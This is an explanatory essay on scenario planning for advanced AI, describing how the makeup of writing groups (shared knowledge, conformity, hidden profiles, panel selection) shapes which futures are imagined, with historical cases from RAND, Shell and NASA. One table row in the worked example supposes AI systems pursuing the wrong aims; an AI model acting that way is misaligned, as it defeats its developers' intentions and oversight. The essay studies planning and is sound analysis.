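# How the makeup of scenario-writing groups shapes which AI futures get imagined and planned for

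## What is a scenario, and at which points do its writers shape it?

A scenario is a detailed account of how the future could unfold, which people write in order to prepare for it. Scenario planning is the practice of writing several such accounts and asking how a plan would fare in each. Armies and companies have used it since the middle of the twentieth century, and governments, AI companies and research groups now use it to prepare for advanced AI. *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of very fast AI progress that appeared in 2025, is a well-known example of a scenario. Writing a scenario involves many decisions about what to include and what to leave out, so it may matter who makes them. A group's makeup means its members' disciplines, employers, countries, gender, age and class, as well as their shared beliefs and social ties.

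*Defining scenario* (Spaniol, 2018) reports that scholars of the field admit confusion about the word "scenario". Most current usage fits the description in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026): planners write a small set of contrasting scenarios, each describing a plausible future and its effects on an organisation's surroundings.

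Unlike a scenario, a forecast states what will happen, or how probable something is, and anyone can score it later. *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) reprints a large oil company's 1978 forecast of world oil demand; by 1984 actual demand was far outside the predicted range. Nobody can mark a scenario wrong in this way, because its writers claimed only that it could happen. *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight* (Ramirez, Lang and colleagues) gives "plausible, not probable" as the standard in the Oxford school of scenario planning. Forecasts can therefore be judged on accuracy, which is how close they come to events, and a set of scenarios on coverage, which is how much of the range of plausible futures it includes. A group can do well on one and badly on the other, for example by forecasting the most likely path correctly but never mentioning a less likely disaster.

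In a tabletop exercise, participants play governments, companies or others as a scenario unfolds. The scenario is their briefing material, and OPAnalytics, in its guidance on war games, advises organisers to hand it out beforehand. Role-play can also change the scenario. Wright, Bradfield and Cairns, in *Evaluation of some of the recent enhancements of the “Intuitive Logics” method*, describe a procedure in which people from outside the writing team play the scenario's stakeholders and say how they would react to an event in it. Their reactions are then written into the next version.

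Scenarios also differ in purpose. Exploratory scenarios describe what could happen, while "normative" ones describe what should happen. In *Conversations with scenario thinker and networker extraordinaire Napier Collyns*, Collyns, who worked on the oil company Shell's early scenarios, told Dawson that once a group has picked the future it wants, it starts to drop the people who favour a different path. This was one practitioner's opinion, prompted by Shell's decision in 2008 to publish a future it would like to see.

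### From RAND to Shell

In the late 1940s, Herman Kahn, a defence analyst at the RAND Corporation, began telling short stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. Leo Rosten, a friend in the film business, suggested calling them scenarios, according to strategy+business' *The man who saw the future*. Kahn insisted that the stories were hypothetical and saw no use for probabilities in them, as Millett recounts in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (2014).

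Pierre Wack, an economist at Shell's French company, borrowed the idea. In his first trial, he crossed two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would open up its oil market, to get four scenarios. He was disappointed, and wrote that combining obvious uncertainties produced only obvious and conflicting strategies. When he and his colleague Ted Newland later ran the work from Shell's headquarters, they studied the interests of each oil-producing country in turn. They saw that Saudi Arabia had little reason to keep pumping more oil for money it could not usefully spend, though Shell's managers had been counting on that oil. Wack concluded that expecting it meant projecting the consuming countries' values onto the producers. His team's 1972 scenarios warned of a supply disruption, and the oil embargo followed in the autumn of 1973.

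Wack also cultivated outsiders whom he called "remarkable people". According to strategy+business, the phrase in French means people with unconventional insights about the world, who need not be especially gifted or eccentric. Collyns, who looked after many of these contacts, told Dawson why they were needed: "If you only spoke to people inside, your ideas dried up." But someone has to choose the outsiders too. When Collyns and four others founded Global Business Network, a consultancy that spread Shell's method, he listed about 400 candidates for its circle of advisers. The five founders went through the names together, and any one of them could veto a candidate. About 60 people remained, and by Collyns's account they happened to be friends of the founders.

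Shell's success has become something of a legend, and much of that legend comes from Wack, who was describing his own department. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on the company's scenario archive, notes that a study at BP also foresaw the squeeze on supply. According to strategy+business, everybody in the industry knew that change in the Arab world was about to upset the oil market, but nobody was prepared to act on it. So the team's achievement was to make some managers take seriously a future they already half knew about. Even that was difficult, and Wack found that in the months after the 1972 presentations, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on them.

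### The workshop method, and what each step can remove

Collyns complained that others had reduced a process that took years of research at Shell to a workshop of three or four days. Such workshops usually follow a method called intuitive logics, and MacKay and Stoyanova (2016) report in *Scenario planning with a sociological eye* that it is the most commonly adopted method. Wright and colleagues divide it into eight stages, starting with the agenda, so someone has already decided whom to invite before the first stage begins.

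Franco, Meadows and Armstrong (2013), in *Exploring Individual Differences in Scenario Planning Workshops*, argue that the selection of participants is crucial to what a workshop achieves, though their argument is theoretical and they did not test it. Two recent cases from Ramirez and colleagues give an idea of who usually takes part. Fazer, a Finnish food company, picked 20 senior staff from departments such as procurement, marketing and finance. Unum, a British insurer, brought in its own specialists, a public affairs consultancy and an executive who had recently held a leading post at a competitor. Unum's group was broader than many firms would choose, but the account mentions no policyholders.

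The group then chooses its question and how far ahead to look. Fazer's planners first asked what would happen if sales volumes or margins fell sharply, but found these questions too focused on the company itself. Asking about the world around it instead led them to a scenario in which climate change damages the crops Fazer buys and countermeasures fail. If a group writing AI scenarios asks how AI could threaten national security by 2030, that wording alone sets aside harms that build up slowly or happen in welfare offices.

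The writers next identify the drivers, the factors they treat as shaping the future, such as the speed of AI progress. They write drivers down alone, then pool them, sort them into clusters and name each cluster. Drivers that nobody in the group thinks of are left out, and people who know the same things are likely to leave out the same ones. The cluster names also affect what the group discusses. In an example from Wright and colleagues, interest rates, zoning rules, demand for rental property and several other notes all go into a cluster called "level of growth in inner city housing". The group then discusses how many homes get built and not who can afford to live in them, although the same notes are relevant to both questions.

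The group now describes two extreme outcomes for each cluster and ranks the clusters by uncertainty and by impact on the question it chose. A factor that would ruin people outside the organisation can therefore rank low on impact. UNDP, the United Nations development agency, warns workshop leaders against treating a driver as certain just because it fits current trends. Planners normally build whatever they regard as certain into every scenario, so a mistake about it affects all four.

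The two drivers that score highest on both counts become the axes of a grid, and its four corners are the scenarios. The wording of an axis can exclude possible futures. UNDP offers the pace of AI adoption as a sample axis, with "rapid, equitable adoption" at one end and "slow, uneven adoption" at the other. This axis leaves out adoption that is rapid but uneven, which many people would think the most likely outcome.

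Sub-groups then write the stories and decide who appears in them. They can easily fill the page with presidents and chief executives and forget the affected population, meaning the people who would bear the consequences whether or not they make any decisions. Wright and colleagues think the standard method yields stories that are "plausible but not very surprising", because writers rely on familiar chains of cause and effect and on whatever is in the news. One remedy they describe is to ask who gains and who loses in each finished story, and under what power structures.

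Last, the group tests its plans against the scenarios, which Franco and colleagues compare to wind tunnels. In one version of this test, the planners list their objectives, rank every strategy against each objective in each scenario, and provisionally choose the strategy with the best total. Objectives they leave off the list don't count toward the total.

Managers can also reject the scenarios. Chermack and colleagues summarise a case at NASA's Johnson Space Center, where a team deliberately drawn from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios that took account of commercial and foreign spaceflight. Many of the centre's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. At a retreat in 2006 they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own, which kept the centre's traditional assumptions, although some of the outsiders' ideas later entered its strategy. The makeup of the group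 that receives the scenarios can therefore undo the effect of choosing the writers carefully.

### A small example: twelve drivers, two axes

A government that wants to know how AI could affect the country by 2035 might invite officials from the defence, trade and science ministries and some engineers from AI companies. Suppose they come up with twelve drivers and keep two as axes: the speed of AI progress (fast or slow) and relations between the United States and China (rivalry or cooperation). These axes would largely determine the four stories, which would leave out the other ten drivers and the futures that depended on them.

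| Driver that the group dropped | A future that went with it |
|---|---|
| Difficulty of making AI systems do what developers intend | Systems pursue the wrong aims even though progress is slow and states cooperate |
| Number of companies with leading systems | Every ministry depends on one supplier, and the supplier fails |
| Public access to powerful models | A small gang uses a free model to attack hospitals' computers |
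| Supply of chips and electricity | Data centres push up household power bills |
| Speed at which employers replace staff | Two regions lose most of their clerical jobs within a few years |
| Distribution of the income from AI | National output rises while wages fall |
| Reliability of software that decides benefit claims | The software wrongly refuses thousands of people |
| Police use of AI surveillance | An elected government turns it on its opponents |
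| Poorer countries' reliance on foreign AI | A provider withdraws, and clinics abroad stop working |
| Public trust in AI | Voters block medical systems that would have saved lives |

If each driver has only two settings, there are 2¹², or 4,096, possible combinations, and 66 pairs of drivers that could have served as axes. Each corner of the grid fixes two drivers and leaves 1,024 combinations of the rest, of which the story in that corner describes one. Coverage isn't simply four in 4,096, because many combinations are implausible or hardly differ from one another. Writers may also mention some of the other ten drivers, such as jobs or surveillance, in passing. But each story gives such a driver one setting, usually whichever seems to fit the axes, and nobody compares a future in which the benefits software works with an otherwise identical one in which it fails.

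The loss shows up when the government tests its plans against the scenarios. Say it is considering a national computing centre, a team of treaty inspectors, and an office to hear appeals from people whom the benefits software has refused. The computing centre and the inspectors do well in some scenarios and badly in others, which gives officials something to discuss. The appeals office has no use in any of them, so it looks like a waste of money. A welfare adviser in the group might have changed that, or might have lost the argument over the ranking. If the group had chosen benefits software and job losses as its axes, the treaty inspectors would have looked like a waste of money instead.

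Real exercises narrow their lists just as sharply. Unum went from 15 topics to two assumptions, about AI's effect on the demand for workers and about government intervention, chiefly in the labour market. This was sensible for a company that insures employees. Computers can handle longer lists, but people still influence the results. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI risk, describes a study by Kilian and colleagues with 14 drivers and 47 possible values in total, which combine into 15,116,544 scenarios. The researchers surveyed experts about each driver and used a computational method to find four scenarios that best matched clusters in the answers. The choice of whom to survey therefore shapes the scenarios much as the invitation list does in a workshop.

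### When leaving something out is a fault

Any usable set of scenarios leaves out nearly everything, so a missing future is not in itself a flaw. Here, "omission" means a plausible failure mode (a distinct way in which the development or use of AI could go badly) or an affected population that the set leaves out. An omission is a fault only if the planners would do something differently after considering what was left out. The government in the example can safely ignore a future in which every computer chip stops working tomorrow, because it is not plausible. It can also ignore a change in how people play online chess, which is plausible but gives it nothing to do. Leaving out the wrongly refused claimants would be a fault, because the appeals office was already on the government's list.

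The people who judge what is plausible are usually the people whose blind spots are in question. NASA's managers considered commercial human spaceflight and found it unrealistic, but since 2020 SpaceX, a private company, has carried NASA's astronauts into orbit. A forecast can be reasonable and still turn out wrong, so it would be unfair to blame the managers on hindsight alone. But their own colleagues had presented that future to them as plausible, and they could have prepared for it without believing it was likely.

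Shell's scenario archive contains almost no mention of the environmental effects of burning fossil fuels, and *Ghost in a Shell* concludes that the planners did not use scenarios to discuss carbon dioxide in the atmosphere until the late 1980s. By then, a warming climate was plausible and mattered a great deal to an oil company looking decades ahead. But the archive is incomplete, and it lacks a confidential report on greenhouse gases that the planners wrote in 1988. Shell also showed its scenarios to governments, whose regulation it feared, so the finished scenarios cannot show whether its planners did not think of the climate in those earlier years or kept it out of documents that ministers would read.

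## How can a group of similar people miss a future that others would see?

A group of scenario writers can leave out a future because no member has heard of it, because a member who knows about it never brings it up, or because someone brings it up and the others drop it. Similarity among the members matters at each of these steps, though not always for the worse. Most of the evidence comes from psychology experiments on students choosing election candidates or solving murder mysteries, so applying it to a scenario workshop takes some guesswork.

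### Nobody knows of it

Suppose each of the n members of a group has the same probability, p, of knowing about a particular failure mode, such as benefits software that wrongly refuses claims. Each member then has a probability of 1 − p of not knowing about it. If the members' knowledge is independent, meaning that one person's knowing makes it no more or less likely that another does, the probability that none of them knows is (1 − p)ⁿ.

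If ten AI engineers each have a 1% chance of knowing about the problem, the group will miss it about 90% of the time, since 0.99¹⁰ is roughly 0.90. If two of them are replaced by people who work with benefit claimants, each with a 30% chance of knowing, the probability of missing it falls to 0.99⁸ × 0.7², or about 45%. It would take 79 engineers to reach the same probability without them. These percentages are only illustrative, but they show how a couple of people who are fairly likely to know about a problem can help more than dozens who probably don't.

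| Group | Chance that nobody knows |
|---|---|
| Ten engineers | 90% |
| Nine engineers and one welfare worker | 64% |
| Eight engineers and two welfare workers | 45% |
| Eight engineers and two welfare workers who know exactly the same things | 65% |
| 79 engineers | 45% |

Replacing engineers with people from other professions also loses what those engineers knew. In a hypothetical case with ten failure modes and ten professions, each person has a 30% chance of spotting the failure mode their profession knows about and a 1% chance of spotting each of the other nine. Ten engineers would miss the engineering failure only 3% of the time, but on average they would miss about eight of the ten failures. A group with one person from each profession would miss between six and seven on average, but it would miss the engineering failure 64% of the time. Most governments would prefer the ten engineers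 if the engineering failure turned out to be the one that kills people.

The assumption of independence often fails too. People who join a group through friends tend to have read the same things and heard the same talks, so each adds less than the formula implies. In the extreme case, ten engineers with identical knowledge miss the problem 99% of the time, just as one would. Outsiders can overlap as well. Two welfare workers from the same office may add little more than one would. The 60 or so friends who advised Global Business Network probably had rather fewer than 60 separate sources of ideas among them. An organiser can do slightly better than the formula's result by picking people whose knowledge overlaps as little as possible.

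The formula also treats each member as either knowing about a future or not. In practice, discussion might lead a group to a future that none of its members had thought of beforehand. But experiments on group discussion give some reason to doubt this, because groups often fail to use even the facts their members already have.

### Somebody knows, but it never comes up

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked 228 students to choose the best of three invented candidates for student body president. The students read about the candidates alone and then met in groups of four. Candidate A was the strongest, with eight good points, four bad and four neutral. Candidates B and C each had four good points, four bad and eight neutral.

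In 18 of the groups, every member read the whole file, and 83% of these groups chose A. In the other 38, each member read only part of it. Each of the four members saw all four of A's bad points but only two of its eight good ones, a different two for each member. The experimenters also split up the rivals' bad points, so B looked better than it was, and in some groups C did too. Together, the members still had the complete file and could have put it together by talking, but only 18% of these groups chose A.

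Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile, because members can identify the best option only by pooling what they know. The experimenters had warned the students that the others might have read different things, but discussion mostly strengthened the views they came in with. Among students whose reading consistently favoured B, 61% preferred B before the discussion and 75% did afterwards.

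Stasser and Titus had expected disagreement to help, because they thought people who argue bring up more facts. So they set up some groups with two members leaning towards B and two towards C. These groups chose A 12% of the time, compared with 24% for groups whose members all leaned towards B, and the difference could easily be due to chance. A workshop in which people argue fiercely about the speed of AI progress may therefore be no more likely to discuss other questions than one in which they agree.

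Their explanation has two parts. People tend to mention facts that support the choice they already favour, partly because others expect them to argue for their own side. And the more members know a fact, the more likely at least one of them will remember and mention it. To illustrate the second effect, suppose each person who knows a fact mentions it with probability q, independently of the others. A fact known to k people then comes up with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. At q = 0.3, a fact known to one member comes up 30% of the time, and one known to eight members comes up about 94% of the time. So even a group that includes someone who knows what the others don't will spend most of its time on what everyone already knew.

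Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to decide which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about facts all three members had, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008), in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, write that groups also fail partly because people have more information than they can remember and best remember what supports their first choice.

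Participants in scenario workshops usually write drivers down alone, which gives some protection because a driver that only one person thought of goes on the wall with the rest. But the group may still drop it when sorting and ranking the drivers, since somebody has to explain why "reliability of benefits software" deserves a high score, and only one person in the room can. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* suggests that groups may overlook less if they believe their task has a demonstrably correct answer. Scenario groups probably don't get this benefit, because nobody believes a scenario has such an answer.

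Friendship may help a group share information. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups of three a murder mystery to solve. When every member had the same clues, groups of strangers were the most likely to name the right suspect. When the critical clues were unshared, groups of friends did better, and so did groups of two friends and a stranger. Strangers tended to add up their opinions, while people who knew one another pooled their information. So recruiting through friends can leave a group with less knowledge but make it better at using what it has. The result for mixed groups is mildly encouraging for anyone who joins an established circle alone, but clues in a murder mystery seldom challenge what the other members believe about the world.

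### Somebody raises it, and the group drops it

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to judge the length of a line after six of his accomplices had given wrong answers aloud. On average, 35% of participants went along with the accomplices, even when the answer was obviously wrong, according to *The power of social influence*, which repeats and extends the experiment.

It is not clear that people give way to a group even more often on questions about the future, where nobody can check the answer. *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* notes that Lalancette and Standing got mixed results when they used something more ambiguous than Asch's lines, and that other critics find his set-up unlike real life. It also cites an experiment by Levitan and Verhulst, in which people changed their political attitudes after meeting a group that unanimously disagreed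 with them, and the change lasted. But that experiment involved no discussion, so its result may not apply to scenario writers, who work mainly through discussion.

*A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists a 2019 experiment by Ušto and colleagues in which 76 political science students in Bosnia and Herzegovina conformed more when the majority belonged to their own group. If this holds more widely, an engineer with an unusual worry would be under more pressure to keep quiet among engineers than a visitor from another field would be. A group of similar people would then lose some of the variety it has.

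MacKay and McKiernan (2010), in *Creativity and dysfunction in strategic processes*, draw on more than 120 scenario projects run from the University of St Andrews between 1988 and 2007. They think a real workshop needs the full support of senior managers but works well only if those managers don't dominate it. Senior teams that have worked together for years come to share beliefs about how their world works and a vocabulary for describing it. These beliefs shape how the team defines the problem at the start, and the exercise doesn't challenge them directly until late in the process. By then, a team that feels threatened may dismiss the scenarios as things that only "may" happen, much as the leaders of NASA's Johnson Space Center did, or insist that its current strategy would work in all of them.

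MacKay and McKiernan also repeat the criticism that white, male, middle-class participants with shared values can dominate scenario writing and disregard other worldviews. They say the problems they describe are common but don't count them, so their account is best read as the experience of people who have run many workshops.

Groups often leave out ideas about the future without anyone overruling them. *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* (Schoemaker and Phadnis, 2026) describes a large American transport company whose managers worked on the future of electric trucks. The discussions were lively, but the team was reluctant to formally present its more futuristic ideas to the top executives because the ideas felt too speculative. The members had guessed what their superiors would think plausible and applied that standard themselves.

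What a group finds plausible depends partly on what is familiar to it. McKiernan's *Prospective Thinking*, a review of research on how people imagine the future, describes an experiment in which van Mulukom and colleagues had people imagine future scenes. Some scenes drew all their details from one part of the person's social life, such as a hiking club, and others mixed details from several parts. People rated the unmixed scenes as more plausible and remembered them more often. Other studies in the review found that people think an event is more likely if they can easily make up a story that leads to it, or if they have imagined it repeatedly.

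A familiar story can seem more plausible than a new one, which is a serious problem for a method that judges scenarios by plausibility. AI researchers who have read and argued about runaway AI for years can tell a story about it fluently, with names, dates and a chain of causes. Another story might describe a benefits office where appeals pile up, the one person who understood the software has left and the minister keeps quoting the savings. It may be just as plausible, but it will probably seem thin to researchers hearing it for the first time. They may then drop it in good faith because they think it is a weak scenario.

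Much of the research concerns individuals imagining events as close as tomorrow, and McKiernan admits that applying it to scenarios set decades ahead may be a leap of faith. In his own comparison of two scenario projects for aged-care providers, managers with little experience outside the sector wrote the less inventive scenarios. That fits the idea, but the two management teams also differed in style.

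### Hodgkinson and Healey's propositions for choosing a team

If knowledge can go to waste inside a group, an organiser has to think about how the members will work together as well as what they know. Hodgkinson and Healey (2008) took this approach to scenario teams in *Toward a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention*. They objected that the evidence for scenario planning was mainly practitioners' anecdotes, and instead used theory from the social and organisational sciences to develop eight propositions. Frith and Tapinos (2020) summarise these propositions in *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis*.

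Two of the propositions are that members should have different backgrounds relevant to the task and that each should, if possible, have worked in more than one kind of job. The rationale is that varied groups process information better. The advice about jobs deserves more attention, because somebody who has been both a programmer and a benefits official can see why a colleague's point about appeals matters and explain it in terms the programmers will follow. In the sampling formula, such a person raises k from one to two.

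Another proposition, drawn from the psychology of social identity (how people see themselves as members of groups), is that organisers should stress the participants' shared fate and common goals so that they come to see themselves as one team. This implies that a mixed team can split into camps. In *Improving Internal Functioning of Cross-functional teams*, Cassematis (2006) reports that a large share of teams drawn from several departments fall short of their potential, and assumes that their members deal with one another both as colleagues and as representatives of rival groups. If a scenario team splits this way, the engineers are likely to hear a point about claimants as the welfare side making its case, reply to it, and carry on as before.

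But a welfare worker who has come to feel like one of the team may find it harder to say that the team is wrong. In the Bosnian experiment, people conformed more to a majority that they regarded as their own group. Neither the experiment nor the propositions show which effect of team identity would be larger in a scenario workshop.

The remaining five propositions concern personality. Hodgkinson and Healey want members who are very open to new experience, very conscientious and fairly agreeable. They also want moderate extraversion, or at least not too many highly extraverted people, and few members high in neuroticism (roughly, a tendency to worry and get upset). The workshop would no doubt be pleasant and productive, but selecting for personality is another filter on who gets invited, and it could remove people who see different dangers. An organiser who followed the advice strictly might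 turn away an anxious, disagreeable person who keeps raising a problem that everyone else has missed.

### Why adding one outsider can fail

Suppose a welfare worker replaces one of the ten engineers. The chance that somebody in the group knows about wrongly refused claims rises from 10% to 36%. If each person who knows has a 30% chance of mentioning the problem, the chance that the group hears about it is only 11%. If the group then keeps half of the points like this that it hears, the problem gets into the finished scenarios about 6% of the time.

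A person invited for her knowledge of welfare may well have a better than 30% chance of speaking up, especially if the organisers have told her what they want from her. But if the group spends most of the day on computer chips and China, she may never find a natural moment to bring up appeals. She may also assume that a room full of AI experts already knows how often such software goes wrong.

If the welfare worker does speak, nobody else can confirm what she says. In 25 of the groups that Stasser and Titus studied, three members started out in favour of one candidate and the fourth preferred another. The lone member's candidate won in none of them. Among the groups that had read only parts of the file, seven chose the strongest candidate, and in all seven at least two members had favoured him from the start. These were students picking between candidates, whereas a scenario group can add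 a point to its list without giving up anything else. But it can keep only two drivers as axes, and at that stage the welfare worker is in much the same position as the lone student.

A second welfare worker would help, but it isn't obvious whether the two should know different things or the same things. If their knowledge is independent, there is a 17% chance that at least one of them both knows about the refused claims and mentions them. If they come from the same office and know exactly the same things, the chance is only slightly lower, at 15%, and whichever of them raises the problem will always have a colleague who can back it up.

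## What have studies of planning workshops and expert panels found?

Most research on real scenario groups is case studies, often by the people who ran the workshops. A case study can show what went wrong in one company, but not whether a different group would have done better. Surveys of expert panels come closer to testing whether a group's makeup matters, because they compare how different kinds of people answer the same questions. Nobody appears to have tested this directly by randomly assigning people to scenario-writing groups and then checking what each group left out.

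### A failure and a success

*Scenario planning interventions in organizations* (Wright, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2008) compares a scenario exercise that failed with one that succeeded. The failed exercise was first described by Hodgkinson and Wright (2002), who interviewed the nine senior managers of a large company they call Beta Co and then took them through the exercise. Beta depended on one main product, and several managers feared that new technology would kill it off. One said that without change "in 10 years from now we won't be here". But they also doubted they could succeed at anything else, and another called the team "talented amateurs" in the fields it might enter. The scenarios confirmed that technology would replace the product. None of the managers' strategies worked across all the scenarios, so the company was left with its existing strategy.

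The success was at ABC Co, a whisky bottler in Scotland. Six of its senior managers answered the same seven interview questions as Beta's, and their main ambition was to bottle 25% more. At the second workshop, the researchers brought in an outsider, one of the "remarkable people" that Wack recommended, to challenge what the managers took for granted. The managers had always thought of flexibility as ABC's great strength, but now they realised that it meant rearranging production whenever a customer ordered late and paying for large stocks of bottles and labels. ABC asked its parent group for more control over the supply chain. By the time the researchers interviewed a director about 18 months later, ABC was managing the supply chain for the whole group.

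Wright and colleagues attribute the difference to stress. They draw on the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who held that people stop looking for a way out if every option seems dangerous and they see no hope of a better one. Such people put off the decision, leave it to somebody else or exaggerate the merits of what they are already doing. These three habits accounted for 33% of the coded statements from Beta's interviews and 13% of those from ABC's. In ABC's interviews, 40% of the coded statements expressed a belief that the current strategy carried no serious risk, compared with none in Beta's, so ABC's managers may have taken the bad news well partly because they had not expected it.

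This theory rests on two companies. The researchers sorted the statements themselves, call their reading "necessarily subjective" and accept that the two teams will have differed in other ways, such as leadership. Their explanation also has little to do with makeup, since each group consisted of senior managers from a single company. The outsider at ABC is the most relevant evidence on makeup. One manager said that a new idea about customers had "blown away my 10 years of previous experience", but nobody ran the same workshops without the outsider, so it is unclear whether the managers would have reached that idea on their own.

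Success here meant that the company changed its strategy. If the aim is coverage, Beta's exercise did quite well, because its scenarios included the future that threatened the company. A government could be in the same position if its scenario group convincingly described mass unemployment but no minister could think of a response.

### Choosing people by thinking style

Franco and colleagues argue that the choice of participants is crucial, and they focus mainly on how participants think. They start from the Myers-Briggs questionnaire, which draws on Carl Jung's theory of psychological types. It separates people who prefer concrete facts ("sensing") from people who look for patterns and possibilities ("intuition"), and people who decide by logic ("thinking") from people who decide by values ("feeling"). Combining the two distinctions gives four styles.

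| Style | Likely contribution to a workshop | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and thinking | Detailed facts and realistic plans | Dislikes looking far ahead; judges by narrow economic criteria |
| Sensing and feeling | Concern for individuals and for agreement | Dislikes looking far ahead; backs whatever the majority would accept |
| Intuition and thinking | Broad patterns and bold leaps | Neglects detail; may ignore sceptics |
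| Intuition and feeling | Wide human and social issues | Neglects detail; may present personal views as facts |

They derive six propositions from this. The first two are that all-intuitive groups will take part more effectively than groups of sensing people, and will feel more committed, united and satisfied. The other four are about coping with a mixture of styles: people can learn to switch styles; they will sometimes have to act against their preferences; "bridgers", whose style is closer to the group's average, can help members at the extremes be heard; and training people to respect one another's styles will help.

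The framework's first two propositions favour uniform groups, so it does not simply favour varied ones. An all-intuitive group might well have a livelier workshop, but a sensing type who asks how many staff the appeals office has, and what happens when two are off sick, could be the one who notices that the plan won't work.

All six propositions are predictions, and nobody appears to have tested them since 2013. Franco and colleagues suggested testing them by coding what each participant says, comparing it with the person's style, and rating the finished scenarios for qualities such as plausibility and internal consistency. Those ratings would not reveal omissions, because a scenario can be plausible and consistent and still leave out everyone who has lost a job. The questionnaire is another weakness. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that people who take it twice get less consistent results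 when it sorts them into types than when it scores them on a scale.

Bodin, Chermack and Coons (2016), in *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style*, studied the reverse question, whether scenario planning changes how people make decisions. They surveyed 170 participants from ten American organisations before and after. On a five-point scale, average scores rose from 2.91 to 4.02 for intuitive decision-making and fell from 3.78 to 2.71 for rational decision-making. Both scores hardly changed among 44 people who did no scenario planning. If workshops really change people this much, the style they arrive with may matter less. But participants were rating themselves at the end of an exercise that encourages imagination, and the researchers did not assign people at random. The researchers also used "intuitive" in a different sense, to mean relying on hunches and feelings.

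### Three small companies

Cornelisse and van Klink, two researchers in Rotterdam, ran half-day workshops at three Dutch companies with between 25 and 150 employees: a metal-bending firm, a waste management firm and a maker of moulded parts. About seven people attended each workshop. They conclude that small businesses need a diverse group for scenario planning to work, though none of their three workshops really had one. They list a diverse group first among four preconditions.

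Only the management team attended the metal company's workshop, because it argued that employees and customers would have no clear opinion about the company's future. The waste company added some interns, and the third company added someone from its sales department. Each group collected over 100 trends, sorted them into 10 to 12 clusters, and voted almost unanimously for the same clusters as the axes for its scenarios. In two of the three companies, the workshop mainly confirmed what people already had in mind.

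Cornelisse and van Klink see signs of groupthink in these votes, though they accept that the participants may have agreed because they knew their industry well. Fairly uniform groups agreed quickly in these cases, but the cases can't show whether a mixed group would have disagreed, or whether its disagreements would have led to better scenarios. The few extra people didn't clearly help either. Participants who weren't managers found it harder to imagine scenarios and kept returning to day-to-day operations. That is a drawback in a workshop about the distant future, but day-to-day operations are also where someone would first notice software refusing valid benefit claims.

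Some other evidence suggests that people in one industry come to share a narrow picture of it. In a study cited by Wright and colleagues, managers of Scottish knitwear firms named almost only other Scottish firms as serious competitors, although Scotland made less than 5% of the world's knitwear.

### Who answers what on an expert panel

In a Delphi study, experts answer a survey anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds, they see one another's answers and may revise their own. If the organisers know enough about the panellists, they can check whether different kinds of people answer differently.

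*Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* (Tichy, 2002) examines Delphi studies of future technology from Germany in 1993 and Austria in 1998. The more highly experts rated their own knowledge of a topic, the more optimistic they were about it. Tichy's explanation is that they were personally involved and underestimated how hard it is to get a technology working and into wide use. Among the top experts, those in business were more optimistic than those in universities or public administration. Tichy therefore recommends panels that mix top specialists with less specialised people from different kinds of employer.

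This evidence is stronger than a case study because many more people took part. *The decision Delphi as a tool of technology policy* (2003) reports that the Austrian study alone ended with 1,127 responses, although the response rate in the first round was only 46%. The study looked 15 years ahead, so in 2002 Tichy could not yet know who had been right. The top experts were more optimistic than other experts, and some of their optimism may have been justified. The study also sought market niches that Austria could dominate, which may have encouraged people in business to talk up their own prospects.

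People in industry are sometimes more pessimistic than academics. Díaz Anadón, Nemet and Verdolini (2013), in *The future costs of nuclear power using multiple expert elicitations*, combined three sets of expert estimates from the United States and Europe. Experts in industry expected costs in 2030 to be 32% higher than academics did, and those in the public sector expected them to be 14% higher. Experts' expectations varied with their employer in both studies, but in different directions. An organiser therefore can't assume that the staff of AI companies are too hopeful and discount what they say.

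A company may also get different answers from its own people than from outsiders. Förster and von der Gracht (2014), in *Assessing Delphi panel composition for strategic foresight*, compared a panel of company insiders with a panel of outsiders and found several significant differences between their evaluations. They suggest consulting the two panels for different purposes and do not declare either one better.

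Spickermann, von der Gracht and Zimmermann (2014), in *Surface- and deep-level diversity in panel selection*, used a Delphi study on the future of travel that combines several means of transport to examine visible differences between panellists and deeper ones such as values. Panellists' values affected how often they chose the extreme ends of the answer scale, while expertise mattered mostly in combination with other characteristics. Age changed the effect of environmental values. Organisers of earlier Delphi studies had mostly chosen panellists for their expertise, but two transport engineers with the same training may answer differently if one cares much more about the environment.

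All these studies compare people's answers to questions that others had chosen. In the Austrian study, panels of experts wrote the questions. Someone who answers such a survey can say that a technology will arrive late, but has little chance to say that the survey ignores the people the technology will put out of work. The studies are therefore fairly good evidence that a group's makeup affects how its members judge the futures they are given, but only indirect evidence about how makeup affects which futures are included.

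Mixing a panel will also correct some errors better than others. Bonaccorsi, Apreda and Fantoni (2020), in *Expert biases in technology foresight*, review biases that can distort experts' judgement, including desirability bias, which means thinking something is more likely because you want it, and anchoring, which means staying too close to the first number you hear. People who want different things will lean in different directions, so a mixed panel may cancel out some of the desirability bias. It will do little about anchoring if everybody heard the same number first. Winkler and Moser, in *Biases in future-oriented Delphi studies*, warn that badly designed Delphi studies can lead to severe biases, so even a well-chosen panel could give biased answers.

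### Which differences matter, and how much?

The US National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) advises organisers of forecasting workshops to seek variety in eleven respects: age, wealth, education, career path, scientific specialisation, culture, religion, country, language, economic philosophy and political perspective. Even with only two categories for each, there would be 2,048 combinations, and few workshops have room for more than about 20 people, so organisers need to know which differences matter most.

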